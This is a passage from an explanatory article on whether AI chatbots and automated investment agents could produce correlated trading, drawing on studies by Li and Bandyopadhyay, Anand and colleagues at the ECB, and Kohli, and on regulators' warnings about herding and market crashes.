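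A regulator who only measured concentration would have missed this. The effective number of models (1 divided by the sum of their squared shares of orders) was about 2.3 with either wording, but a different model dominated with each. In another test, about a company raising money by issuing shares, wording had an even larger effect on which models traded, but the surplus of sales hardly changed because the shifts offset one another.

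The longer texts added new claims as well as a different tone. Li and Bandyopadhyay therefore ran a larger test on six other events, with a plan fixed in advance. Both versions stated the same facts, but one added a favourable and an unfavourable opinion about them. On average, the opinions shifted 21 percent of the trading decisions from one model to another, and 14 percent when the researchers repeated the test with new wording. The same models gained in both sets of texts for only three of the six events, so it would be hard to predict which models a given text will favour. Net purchases, however, fell in all six events with both sets of texts.

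These models are much weaker than current chatbots, and the opinions also made the texts longer, which might itself have affected the results. The study doesn't measure whether prices became less accurate. But real chatbots differ in how often they recommend doing nothing, so counting the companies whose models investors use may not show how varied the investors' orders will be.

### When identical models disagree

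Even identical models can make different choices when the right choice depends on what everyone else does. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper published by the European Central Bank (ECB), simulated an investment fund with 50 investors. Thirty of them could either take out 1 unit immediately or wait. Withdrawals force the fund to sell assets at a loss, which the remaining investors bear. With θ for the strength of the fund's investments and W for the number who withdraw, someone who waits receives

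2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W).

If θ is 0.6, waiting pays 1.20 when nobody withdraws and about 0.79 when all 29 others do. Waiting is better as long as fewer than 20 others withdraw, so each investor has to guess what the rest will do. GameStop shareholders faced a similar problem when they decided whether to hold their shares.

The researchers gave this decision to 30 separate copies of DeepSeek's R1 model, all with the same instructions. When θ was so low or so high that the others' choices didn't matter, the copies agreed. In between, some waited and others withdrew. Their written reasoning showed that some expected the others to wait and some expected them to withdraw, and the instructions gave them no reason to prefer either guess. A shared model therefore doesn't always produce identical trades, although these results come from only one model.

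The copies agreed more in another version, where each received a slightly different estimate of θ instead of its exact value. All of them reasoned that each of the others would withdraw if its estimate fell below a certain level, and they adopted the same rule.

Anand and colleagues also tested simpler programs that learn by trial and error, a method already common in automated trading. These withdrew far too often when the fund might fail and pay nothing. Suppose withdrawing always pays 1, while waiting pays 2 four times out of five and 0 otherwise, an average of 1.6. Each failure lowers the program's estimate of the value of waiting by 10 percent, so five failures in a row take it from 1.6 to below 1. The program then withdraws and seldom finds out that waiting would have paid more. Many programs trained this way could all leave a sound fund. Language models in the same test mostly compared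 average payoffs and were hardly affected by the risk of failure.

### What happens when selling is automatic

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulates a future in which AI agents manage people's investments. Each client's agent forms a view of 20 large American companies, chooses how much of each to hold, checks the portfolio's risk every day and places the orders. The agents follow mathematical rules and are not language models. Kohli bases the similarity of their views on measurements of real language models, and uses actual share returns from 1990 to 2022.

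Agents' views have something in common if they use the same company's model, and also because different companies' models tend to agree. With h for the part of a view that is specific to the client, c for the part of the models' views that all companies' models share, and H for the sum of the companies' squared market shares, the correlation between two clients' views is

r = (1 − h)[c + (1 − c)H].

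In September 2026 one company had 80.5 percent of chatbot use worldwide, which makes H about 0.66. Kohli assumes an h of 0.4 and uses a c of 0.48 from Ross and colleagues. The correlation is then 0.49, so the views of millions of clients are only as varied as those of about two independent investors. The equivalent number of investors would be only 3.5 even if no company had a significant market share.

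The same kind of calculation gave an effective number of at most 23 for the German broker's clients before smartphones, though that calculation used trades rather than views. The effective number here depends heavily on the assumed value of h. It would be about six if 80 percent of each view were specific to the client.

In the simulation, shared views mostly cause crowding in individual companies' shares. An agent that likes one company buys its shares and sells others, so the total invested in the market hardly changes. When Kohli made the agents act more boldly on their views, the largest price moves they caused in individual shares grew, but the market-wide falls they caused did not.

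Market-wide selling comes from automatic safety rules. Half the agents aim for a fixed level of volatility and keep only

target volatility/current volatility

of their usual holdings when the market becomes more volatile than that. If the target is 12 percent and volatility rises to 24 percent, a client with $100,000 in shares sells $50,000. Thirty percent of agents have a rule that halves their holdings after a loss of 15 percent. Each rule makes sense for one client. When many agents apply the same rule to the same data, though, their sales push prices down and make the market more volatile, which triggers more sales. In October 1987, American institutions had $60 billion to $90 billion under formulas that sold as prices fell, and their selling contributed to the crash.

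Kohli measures how far the agents alone push the market down over five days, and looks at the worst 1 percent of cases. This tail loss was 0.6 percent when agents managed 1 percent of the market, 1.4 percent when they managed 5 percent and 2.2 percent when they managed 15 percent. It was about one and a half to two times as large as with automated advisers that had the same views but reviewed portfolios once a month on different days. The market's ordinary volatility hardly changed, so a regulator watching only volatility would have seen no warning.

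The effect also depended on how fast prices fell. When Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with agents managing 10 percent of the market, the fall was 8.6 percentage points deeper. In a replay of the 2008 crash, the fall was slightly shallower because the agents sold early and started buying again before prices reached their lowest point.

### Would varying the rules work?

Kohli tested several ways to reduce the tail loss when agents managed 5 percent of the market:

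| Remedy | Change in tail loss |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular AI companies instead of one dominant one | No clear change |
| Making 80 percent of each view specific to the client | +6% |
| Adding a lot of random variation to agents' views | +12% |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
| Capping agents' trading when it becomes very heavy | −35% |
| Giving clients' safety rules different settings | −52% |
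| The last three together | −63% |

The 63 percent reduction would cut a tail loss of 1.4 percent to about 0.5 percent. When Kohli varied other assumptions, such as how quickly prices recover, the combination still reduced tail losses by 59 to 70 percent. It had no measurable cost to clients on average, though those whose agents happen to sell last could still lose money.

Having more AI companies doesn't help in this test, largely because of how Kohli built the model. A client's AI company affects only the agent's views, while all agents use the same risk data and similar safety rules. If each company wrote its own rules, more companies would also mean more varied rules, which was the remedy that worked best on its own. The agents' views also have limited power to cause a market-wide fall, because agents can make only modest changes to a client's usual portfolio. The model therefore doesn't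 cover a chatbot that persuades millions of people to sell all their shares.

Having more companies reduced the market's fall when only one company's model went wrong. Kohli gave some agents a falsely pessimistic view for five days. The market fell by 1.05 percent when this affected the dominant company's model, compared with 0.19 percent when it affected the model of one of ten equal companies. Having ten companies would have made almost no difference if all their models had received the false information.

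The model represents other investors only by a rule for how prices respond to sales. In reality, some would buy when prices fell too far, which would reduce the damage. Others might learn that agents spread their trades over five days and sell before them, much as some investors probably traded ahead of Chile's pension administrators. Spreading out sales may therefore work less well once professionals know about it.

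Few of today's chatbot users resemble the clients in this model. Even Mezzi's users did not act on most of its assistant's buy recommendations. Safety rules that trigger share sales without the client's approval would bring people much closer to Kohli's scenario than switching chatbots would.

### How the warnings compare

Several authorities have warned about correlated trading by AI. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, listed market correlations among AI's main risks in 2024. Kohli also cites a 2024 International Monetary Fund warning about herding and concentration.

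Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden told a committee of Parliament in April that financial firms did not yet seem to use advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). She rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach, and said it was working with other countries on simulations of when AI agents might herd. The Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) adds that the risks may grow quickly as firms expand their use of AI.

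In *Agents of change*, a speech at an ECB conference in June, Breeden (2026) warned that AI agents could make a crisis more volatile if they "respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers", according to Seers (2026). She also said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks, but that this could change quickly.

Her warning fits the simulations well, because it depends on agents reacting alike in a crisis, not on how many companies supply them. Hansen and Lee's results are some reason to worry less about models copying one another, but none of these results rules out many agents selling on the same trigger. The simulations are a better reason to prepare for that danger than to claim it already exists.

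Regulators worry about correlated trading, but they have more urgent concerns. FSB (2026) stressed the risk of cyberattacks using the most advanced models when it announced its chair's letter to finance ministers in August. The letter separately mentioned growing use of borrowed money in share and bond markets. Kohli's model leaves out borrowing, which can also force investors to sell when prices fall.

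Regulators would need better data to see correlated trading develop. Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) reports the FSB's view that market correlations are particularly hard to monitor. Anand and colleagues want regulators to collect information on the kinds of AI that investors use, because different kinds behaved very differently in their tests. Kohli proposes that platforms report only their agents' combined purchases and sales, which would protect clients' privacy. In the simulations, an index based on those totals predicted later tail losses fairly well, but the AI companies' market shares did not predict them.

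The index has not yet been tested in a real market, and it would cover only trades that agents place. Britain's main survey of AI in finance also leaves out people who ask a chatbot and then place their own orders, because it covers regulated firms.
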